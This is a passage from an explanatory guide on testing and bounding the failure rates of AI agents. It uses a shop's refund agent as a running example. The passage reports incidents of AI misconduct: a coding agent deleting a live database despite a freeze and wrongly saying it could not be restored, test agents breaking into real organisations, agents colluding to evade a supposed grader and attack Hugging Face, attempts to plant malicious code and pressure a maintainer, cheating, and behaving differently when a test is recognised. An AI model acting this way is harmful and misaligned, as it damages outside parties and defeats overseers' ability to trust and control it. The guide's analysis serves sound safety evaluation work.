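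Pairwise testing can reduce the number of tests much further by breaking several assumptions in the same test. The last column of the table shows a set of six tests that does this. Everything is normal in test 1. Each assumption fails in three of the other five tests, and no two fail in the same three. Any two groups of three out of five must overlap, so at least one test breaks both assumptions. Because the groups differ, each assumption also fails in a test where the other holds. The six tests therefore cover all four combinations of holding and failing for every pair. By the same method, 20 assumptions need only eight tests, since there are 35 ways to choose four of the seven tests after the first.

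The drawback of combining faults is that one can hide another. Test 4 includes both the expired login and the missing confirmation, but with an expired login there is no payment to confirm. When a test with six broken assumptions fails, staff must also work out which one caused the failure. For the refund agent I would run the 56 separate tests, since five runs of each is only 280 runs. The compact version is more attractive when there are dozens of conditions or each run is expensive.

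### Visible and silent faults

Agents cope much better with an error message than with a wrong answer that looks normal. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with 400 simulated tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. They made chosen tools return either an error or wrong data in the correct format, such as a negative stock count. In some tests the fault affected only the first call, so a retry would work, and in others it lasted. When a lasting fault left no other way to finish the task, stopping properly counted as success.

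They also tried a second version of the prompt that warned about tool failures. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Error message, first call only | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, lasting | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
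| Wrong data, first call only | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data, lasting | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The warning helped a great deal and did little harm when the data was correct, so the shop should try one in the refund agent's instructions. But even with a warning, both models failed on most tasks with wrong data. Stronger models released since then may do better.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with five agent set-ups and 12 types of fault. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned poor data. The gap is large, but the exact figures don't mean much because there were ten tests per fault and several of the models were small.

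This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled injected faults well. The faults they injected were visible and usually brief. A forecaster who reads that an agent is "robust to tool failures" should check whether any of the tested failures were silent.

### Faults copied from real bug reports

Testers who invent their own faults may choose unrealistic ones. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based their mix of faults on bug reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects and had a language model sort them. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent,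 meaning they would last until somebody fixed the tool.

The team then ran two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights, in three different agent programs on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: normally, with the injection program connected but inactive, and with faults. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the completed runs out of 10. Runs that didn't finish under faults scored 0.

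With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and program, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Agents usually carried on and produced a poor result. A shop that monitored only whether its agent had finished would detect almost none of this decline in quality.

The larger model was no better at coping with faults. It finished 91.1% of the runs that had them, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, though this difference could be due to chance. Two models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

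The fall in scores also overstates how much the agents are at fault. If a tool is permanently broken, a good answer may be impossible, and the best the agent can do is explain the problem. Iannillo and colleagues call their mixture of faults a stress test because people are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones. The test therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate that an ordinary shop should expect.

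Tian and colleagues left at least one way to reach the right answer in every task, such as a retry or another tool. Even so, the best of 12 models solved only 51.3% of the 1,106 tasks. That model did best on tasks with unexpected output formats, solving 75% of them, and worst on tasks with garbled requests, solving 35%.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

Small fault tests can easily mislead. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models on 20 tasks under various conditions, for a total of 1,280 runs. The success rate was 98.75% when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits, where a tool refuses requests that come too fast. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the four-run difference could easily be chance. The evidence on wording is stronger. When Gupta reworded tasks and added distractions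 and corrections, one model's successes fell from 155 to 141 out of 160.

Testers should also record whether the fault reached the agent. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on never encountered one, in some cases because the agent made no tool calls. The task score fell by 60% when those runs were included and by 67% when they were left out.

It can also be unclear what an agent did wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of simulated retail and airline agents. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had changed nothing. An agent can discover this if it decides to check the booking. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of those runs, and only afterwards in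 the other 27.

The repair depends on when the refund agent checked the payment record. If it told a customer that her money was on its way, then checked the record and found no refund, the shop should make it check before it writes. If it had already seen that there was no refund and wrote the email anyway, an earlier check wouldn't help.

The test environment may itself rest on false assumptions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a medical benchmark in which a tool returns a success message for updates to a patient's record, although by design it never writes anything. The grader counts that message as proof of the update. Before trusting any result from their test copy, staff at the shop should therefore make a few refunds in it by hand and check that they appear in its payment records.

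Some tests don't need a live model. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) saved 96 model responses and replayed them through the surrounding program while crashing it at chosen moments. Like the earlier replays of recorded requests, this tests only the program. In 200 trials where the program crashed after an action or received the same request again, simpler versions of the program repeated the action 117 times. A version with several safeguards never repeated it. The safeguards included a code identifying each action, so that the receiving system could reject a repeat, and a check after a crash for whether the action had happened.

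With that check switched off, the program still never repeated an action, but in all 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. The shop would issue no double refunds, but it would accumulate cases in which nobody knows whether the customer has her money. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and he tested his own program on simulated record-keeping tasks.

### Estimating what testing has missed

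Even a good list of assumptions will have gaps. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how large they are. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the shop runs the agent on 200 cases drawn at random from ordinary business. Staff write down every kind of unexpected event, such as an order split between two parcels or a customer who replies in Portuguese. Some kinds turn up repeatedly, but 12 turn up exactly once, each in a different run. The next run then has about a 12/200, or 6%, chance of showing a kind nobody has seen.

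This is because the order of the runs doesn't matter, so any of the 200 was equally likely to come last. The last run would have shown staff something new only if it contained one of the 12 kinds that no other run had. Twelve of the 200 runs did, so the last run had a 6% chance of showing something new, and the next run has almost the same chance.

The algebra is short. Suppose event kind i appears in a run with probability p_i, and there are n runs.

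- The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1).
- The expected number of unseen kinds that appear in the next run is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

Dividing the first by n gives Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which differs from the second only by a factor of (1 − p_i) in each term. For rare kinds this factor is almost 1. Kinds that turned up many times don't enter the estimate, because the shop already knows about them.

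The estimate from 200 runs is imprecise. If five other kinds turned up exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1.5% to 10.5%. More runs narrow the range and reveal more of the unseen kinds. If the shop reached 1,000 runs and the number of kinds seen exactly once was still only ten, the estimate would be 1%.

The main assumption is that the 200 test cases come from the same mixture as future cases, so a sale, a new payment supplier or a new model can suddenly make the estimate useless. The estimate also has to exclude the fault-injection runs, because the shop chose how often those faults occurred.

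The result also depends on how staff define a "kind". If they record every payment problem as one kind, fewer kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though the agent hasn't changed. The estimate also measures only how often something new will happen, not how much harm it will do, so a customer writing in Portuguese counts the same as a $6,000 refund.

Finally, staff can count only the events they notice. If an agent reads other customers' orders without any visible effect, staff will not count it unless somebody looks at the log.

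### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible".

The false assumption was that development work couldn't affect live data. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and production. Anyone at the company who checked the database settings for this could have seen the problem, though a customer might not have had access to them. An engineer could also have run a simple test without a language model by putting a dummy record in the live database, trying to delete it from the development side, and checking whether it was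 still there.

The agent's choice was a separate surprise. Lemkin had asked for a freeze on changes, so someone who read his instructions would have predicted that the agent would leave the data alone. Testers would have to run the agent many times on a disposable copy with a freeze in place to find out how often it ignores one.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he managed to do so. Whether a backup works is another assumption to test beforehand, by restoring data from it rather than asking the agent. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases changes the environment, so it protects the live data whatever the agent does.

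### Anthropic's test machines

A year later, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests asked a model to break into fictional targets on a closed network, and the prompt stated that there was no internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

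Reading the agent's parts would have made a forecast worse here, because the prompt, one of those parts, contained the false statement. Someone would have had to check the environment, either by inspecting the network settings or by running a script on each test machine before the first run to try to contact a harmless outside address. Anthropic's list of measures that might have prevented the incidents includes checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests.

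The models' choices differed once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the early part of each run, when the models had good reason to believe the prompt. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Newer models seemed to behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. For a proper test, testers would build a sealed network containing convincing signs that a target is real, still tell the models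 that they have no internet access, and count how often each model stops.

If each incident counts as a kind, one kind appeared in four runs and the other two in one run each. A rough Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind in the next run is then 2/141,006, or about 1 in 70,000. Over another 141,006 runs, we would expect at most about two new kinds. This assumes the same models and the same faulty set-up, which Anthropic has set out to change, and it treats runs of the same test as independent. The first incidents happened in April but nobody noticed them until July, so before the review the tally would have been zero and this estimate impossible to make.

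### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly cut off from the others, on a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

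The most important false assumption was that the agents were isolated. They all used an internal service that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Reading one agent's instructions and tools would have shown that it could use the service, but not that other agents could see what it did there. The service's documentation, or an engineer who knew it well, might have revealed this. Testers could check for the problem directly by running two simple programs in separate environments and seeing whether either could detect the other.

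OpenAI also assumed that the agents could complete their tasks, but some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given an impossible task. Testers could have checked for this reaction by deliberately including a few impossible tasks and watching what the agents did.

The agents also had false beliefs about their environment. They thought the scoring program would read their records to check how they had reached an answer, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built such a check. Much of their joint work was aimed at evading this supposed check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A forecaster who knew exactly how the scoring worked would still have predicted the agents' behaviour badly, because the agents believed it worked differently.

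METR describes agents that joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to review more than a thousand very long records, so the numbers are approximate. Repeated tests of a single agent could have shown how it reacts to an impossible task, but not how it reacts to hundreds of other agents with the same problem, because there would have been no messages from them for it to find.

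## Setting an upper limit on rare behaviour from test runs

The Good–Turing estimate covers surprises of any kind, but the manager is often worried about one specific event, such as a request to refund more than the order's price. Suppose staff run the agent on 1,000 different past orders, and it never makes this mistake. The true rate may be zero, or it may be 1 in 5,000, in which case there was an 82% chance that all 1,000 runs would be clean. The manager can't tell from the clean runs which is true, but she can use them to limit how high the rate can plausibly be.

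### The rule of three

If the event has probability p in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a behaviour never occurs in n independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs would be less than one in twenty. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

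| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 122 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first two rows come from solving step 1 exactly, because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small. If a refund run takes a minute and costs 3 cents, the runs in the last row would cost $9,000 and take 208 days one after another, although the shop could do many at once.

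After 1,000 clean runs, the manager should plan for the possibility that 0.3% of refunds go wrong, but shouldn't expect that many, because 0.3% is an upper limit and not an estimate. If staff looked for 20 different mistakes and found none in any run, the same limit applies to the rate at which any of the 20 occurs.

Repairing and retesting can make the calculated limit unreliable. Suppose 0.3% of runs go wrong. Staff test 1,000 orders, find a bad run, reword the instructions and test another 1,000. If their changes have no effect, each new set still has a 5% chance of being clean, and there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 sets will be clean. Someone who sees only the clean set will be too confident. Staff should therefore report every set they ran, or finish the repairs before doing one final test.

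### From a rate to a number of events

Multiplying the rate by the number of runs in service gives the expected number of events. If the shop handles 50,000 refunds a year, a limit of 0.3% allows up to 150 excessive requests a year on average. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would average half an event a year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or 39%.

To show with 95% confidence that she should expect fewer than one event a year, the manager needs an upper limit of 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 test runs without an event. In general, she needs three times as many test runs as there will be real runs in the period. A shop could perhaps do that many, but the provider of a model that answers billions of requests a day could not.

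### When some runs contain the event

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

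Ten events in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%. The usual exact 95% interval for the true rate, the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from about 4% to 15%. At the lower end, 122 runs would produce 10 or more events only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, they would produce 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For k events in n runs, a spreadsheet gives the ends as BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) and BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k).

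That calculation is correct, but it answers a question that nobody should ask, because the rate depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

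(For zero events, this kind of interval gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.)

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, that model's rate would have produced about 25 runs with unsanctioned actions. The pooled 8.2% mostly reflects how AISI divided its runs among the models. Pooling also makes the five models with no events look safer than their own runs can show. They had about nine runs each on average, and nine runs without an event are compatible with a rate of up to about a third.

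Test conditions also varied. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) notes that some runs on the harder network accidentally used the other network's instructions, which made the task seem unsolvable. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules, although some agents also broke them with the right instructions. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI hasn't shown that it tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions. Even the separate rates in the table are therefore poor evidence about which model is worse.

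AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. These rates don't apply to a model that has its filters on and clearer instructions.

### Runs that are not independent

The intervals also assume that one run can't affect another, and in AISI's tests some did. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that left its GitHub login in a public place for other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might have been clean if earlier ones had been, so the true uncertainty is wider than 10% to 36%. Counting actions instead of runs would make the problem worse, because most of the 19 actions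 AISI catalogued came from one agent's sustained effort.

The shop can create a similar problem without noticing. Suppose its 1,000 clean runs come from 50 orders run 20 times each. If the mistake depends only on random draws, the runs are independent and the limit is 0.3%. If it depends only on the order, as agent A's mistakes did, the shop has just 50 independent results and a limit of 6%. Unless staff know which case is closer to the truth, they should use 6%.

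Staff may also miss events. If they notice a share d of them, a clean record limits p × d to 3/n, so the limit on p is 3/(n × d). If a monitoring program catches 60% of excessive requests, for example, 1,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.5%. Staff can measure d by planting known bad runs among the records and counting how many the program flags.

AISI had this problem in another set of cybersecurity tests, where it counted how often models cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats such counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards wasn't a reliable way to find the missed cases, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

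### Events too rare to count

One AISI agent spent 34 hours trying to get its malicious code accepted, according to The Hacker News. Three hundred thousand runs of that length would take more than 1,100 years of machine time, so showing that such behaviour is very rare requires a better method than counting how often it occurs in test runs.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a bad result is much rarer than 1 in n, n samples will almost always contain none, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied a small version of this problem, estimating how often a particular token is the model's top choice for inputs of a given kind.

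One approach searches for inputs that make the model produce a given rare token, then corrects for the search. If the search makes such inputs 1,000 times more common, each one found counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Another approach takes the set of numbers the model computes for each input just before it scores the tokens, splits each set into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations to check.

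Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an output sampled for that query will show the behaviour. A customer's message that gets a correct reply today may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an excessive refund. That probability is useful information that an ordinary test, which records only whether an output was bad, would usually miss.

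1. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p. They can do this by sampling many outputs or, for one specific text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Using the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line, ln(S) = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. The worst query in a deployment of n should have a share of about 1/n, so they extend the line to ψ = −(ln n + b)/a and convert this back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

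The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from shorter records. For many sources of data, the highest values follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight.

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 customer messages has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the mistake, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In powers of ten, p has gone from −6 to −4, so each later step also multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

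| Messages | Chance that the worst one triggers the mistake | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Running the 1,000 messages once each would almost certainly produce no excessive refunds. But according to the forecast, 100,000 messages would probably include one that triggers an excessive refund about once in 60 attempts.

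The probability of at least one mistake over n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of a mistake on query i. It can be high even if every pᵢ is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a mistake, the probability of at least one is 86%.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. Their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been far larger. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores,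 had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

These forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the team sampled at least 100 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The forecasts also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt varied instead of the query. But an answer to such a question may not match what an agent would do in a real task.

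The method has several weaknesses. It relies on the ten highest scores, so an unlucky choice of test queries can distort its estimate. The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and didn't test what happens when customers change their habits or deliberately look for weaknesses.

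Jones and colleagues scored one reply at a time, but an agent run involves many outputs. The shop could save the prompt from the point of the refund decision in 1,000 past cases, measure the chance of an excessive request for each prompt, and extrapolate from the results. This would miss mistakes that begin earlier in a run and lead to a prompt unlike any of those saved.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

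*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports faults in both of Wu and Hilton's approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining parts wrongly assumes that they vary independently, which mostly makes the estimates too high.

Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into stages. If an event needs six stages in a row, and one case in ten passes each, its probability is one in a million. Estimating six chances of 1 in 10 takes far fewer samples than observing a one-in-a-million event directly. They tested this on very small models, for single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat recombination on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates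 counted as much worse, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be welcome when setting a safety limit.

Their program needs the numbers inside the model, but the shop can apply the same principle to whole runs by injecting faults. Suppose the shop's records show that 1 in 1,000 payment confirmations goes missing, which could lead the agent to pay a refund twice. Staff inject this fault into 200 runs on different orders, and the agent never pays twice. By the rule of three, the chance of a double refund after a lost confirmation is below 1.5%. Double refunds from this cause therefore affect fewer than 0.001 × 0.015 of all orders, or 1.5 in 100,000. Direct counting would need 200,000 runs without a double refund to establish the same limit.

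This limit depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure being right and on the injected fault resembling a real one. If real confirmations mostly go missing on busy days, when the order record is also out of date, staff have to recreate both the missing confirmation and the outdated record. The limit also doesn't cover double refunds with other causes.

### A new model needs new runs

A limit applies only to the model that staff tested, which is another reason to pin the version. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) show how far a successor can differ in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has already failed at a hard hacking challenge and appears to have internet access. Other language models simulated every tool result, so no real systems were at risk. The team ran each scenario five times and recorded whether the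 agent tried to insert malicious code into outside software that the target might use.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If Sol's figure came from about 500 independent runs, its exact confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 9%. A forecaster could reasonably have used 9% as an upper limit for Sol, but that limit would have been far too low for Astra. A forecast for Astra based on GPT-5.5's rate of zero, which came from fewer scenarios, would have been even further off.

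Newer models don't always misbehave more. In AISI's separate count of cheating, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. An older model may also have a count of zero because it couldn't do the harmful thing, in which case its record doesn't show how often a more capable replacement would do it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Sol failed every attempt at a hacking test that GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 times out of 12.

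Changing the instructions also requires new runs. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement, but the exact interval for the new attack rate is 2% to 20%, and it should be wider because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

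These percentages are not forecasts for ordinary use, because the team chose situations likely to produce the behaviour and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. But some runs hit the 200-turn limit while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. For the same reason, the shop should let its test runs go on for as long as real ones.

### When the agent recognises the test

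A test is a poor guide if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. AISI calls this recognition evaluation awareness. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in about a tenth to a half of samples, depending on the test.

Suppose the refund agent recognises the test in half of its 1,000 clean runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 500 runs are then evidence about real service, so the limit doubles to 0.6%. If it recognises a tenth of them, the limit rises only to 0.33%. The shop can make this correction only when the agent writes down that it recognises the test. If the agent recognised every test without mentioning it, even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about real service.

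A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying its target was simulated. They think this may explain part of the difference between Astra and the older models, but they can't say how much. The stated reason may also be an excuse. Astra once called its environment fake, claiming that a 64-character code had only 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

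More realistic tests help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a testing program whose runs the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment. That was in April, and Astra later spotted genuine errors in AISI's improved simulations, so testers need to repeat the check with each new model. More simply, the shop can run the agent on today's real orders and hold each payment until a member of staff approves it. The agent then has nothing artificial to notice before it requests a payment.

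### Wording the claim

"The agent never refunds too much" claims more than any number of test runs can support. "The agent is 99.7% safe" is no better, because it turns a limit on one mistake into a general score. After 1,000 clean runs, the manager could write:

> We ran the refund agent once on each of 1,000 orders drawn at random from August 2026. It never requested more than the order's price. If future orders are similar, we are 95% confident that it will do so on fewer than 3 orders in 1,000, or fewer than 150 a year at our current volume. This limit applies to the model version, instructions and tools we tested.

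She should add how staff checked the runs, how many earlier sets they tested and whether the agent showed signs of recognising the test. If the 1,000 runs came from only 50 orders, she should give the 6% limit instead.

When a test does find events, a report should give the counts first, separately for each model and set of conditions, for example: "With internet access on and cyber classifiers off, 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, and some of those runs used accounts left by others." AISI says in its report that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

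## Restricting actions and correcting errors at each step

The methods so far are ways to predict what the model will do. The shop can also design the system so that a claim about it holds whatever the model outputs. For example, nobody needs to test whether the refund agent will delete an order, because none of its tools can do that. Staff can check this by reading ordinary code, and it stays true when the shop changes the model.

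Such a claim bounds the agent's failures but doesn't give their frequency. Restrictions also block some actions that the shop would have wanted. The main choices are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest, followed by a method that corrects errors by voting.

### Removing tools and permissions

An agent can't use a tool that its connecting code doesn't offer or a login that it doesn't have. Withholding tools and logins is the strongest restriction, because no program has to judge the model's output while the agent runs. It works best when the outside system enforces it. If the agent's database login is read-only, even a badly written tool can't change an order. Replit made this kind of fix when it separated its development databases from live ones.

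Permissions can also vary by task. *ActGov* (2026) describes a program that gives an agent only the tools its task needs, then checks each call against further rules. If a customer asked for a delivery date, the agent would get the order lookup and email tools but not the refund tool.

Restricting an agent's actions can make it less capable, as Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) show in *Language-Based Agent Control*. Their example agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run any code, it can sort and filter the entries, but it can also write an invented one to the file. If it can write only through a tool that fetches an entry and saves it in one step, it can't add an invented entry. But it also can't run code over the results, so to find the earliest paper the model has to look through the entries one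 at a time. Zhou and colleagues' own system lets the agent write programs, but checks each one before it runs and rejects any that could save data from outside DBLP.

Removing tools fails to restrict an agent when a remaining tool can do more than its name suggests. For example, a tool that runs any command can do nearly everything the removed tools did. The restriction may also exist only in the prompt, as it did on Anthropic's test machines.

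### Fixing the order of steps in code

Normally the model chooses each action, but the shop can instead write the order of steps in ordinary code and call the model only where a step needs language. An early example is Dendron, a programming library that Kelley built around behaviour trees, a method from computer games and robotics (*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, 2024).

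A behaviour tree has two main kinds of control node. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node runs its branches in order and stops at the first success. The refund agent could be a fallback node with two branches. The second passes the case to staff. The first is a sequence:

1. Code checks that the order belongs to this customer.
2. Code checks that it arrived within the last 30 days.
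3. The model answers yes or no to whether the message reports a fault.
4. Code refunds the recorded price.
5. Code sends a standard letter.

The model answers a single yes-or-no question. Dendron can get this answer by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so no other output is possible. At worst, a wrong answer makes the shop issue one refund it doesn't owe, at the recorded price, or sends a genuine case to staff. The tree also has no branch that retries a payment, so a lost confirmation can't lead to a second refund in the same run.

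Kelley warns that a fixed list of answers can distort the choice. If the model puts most of its probability on "PC" and the list contains only "computer", a worse option may score higher. The larger drawback is that the tree handles only what its programmer foresaw. It sends a customer who just wants a new lid to staff, although an ordinary agent might have arranged one. And if step 4 copies the price without its currency, every order in yen will go wrong.

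### Short tasks with limited roles

Some work is too varied for a fixed sequence of steps. Eric Drexler, who writes about AI safety, proposes dividing it among model calls with separate roles. One call proposes plans, another evaluates them, a person chooses one, and another call carries out a step. Each call is a short task with set inputs and a set range of actions, and by default it keeps no memory of earlier calls. The same model can fill all the roles with different prompts. Drexler assumes that models usually do roughly what people want but sometimes make serious mistakes. He therefore thinks that little should depend on any one proposal, and that people should be able to revise a plan while it is under way.

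In the shop, one call could read the customer's message and fill in a form with the order number and the type of complaint. A second call would see only the form and the policy and recommend a decision. A third would write the letter, without access to payments. An error in the first call could reach the second only through the form, which staff can check.

The division is only as strong as the limits on what each call can see and do. A prompt that tells a model it is "the evaluator" does not guarantee those limits. An evaluator built from the same model may make the same mistakes as the proposer, and notes passed between tasks can carry over old errors. The form also loses information. For example, if it has no field for replacements, the second call can't take into account that the customer has already received one.

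### Checking each action against written rules

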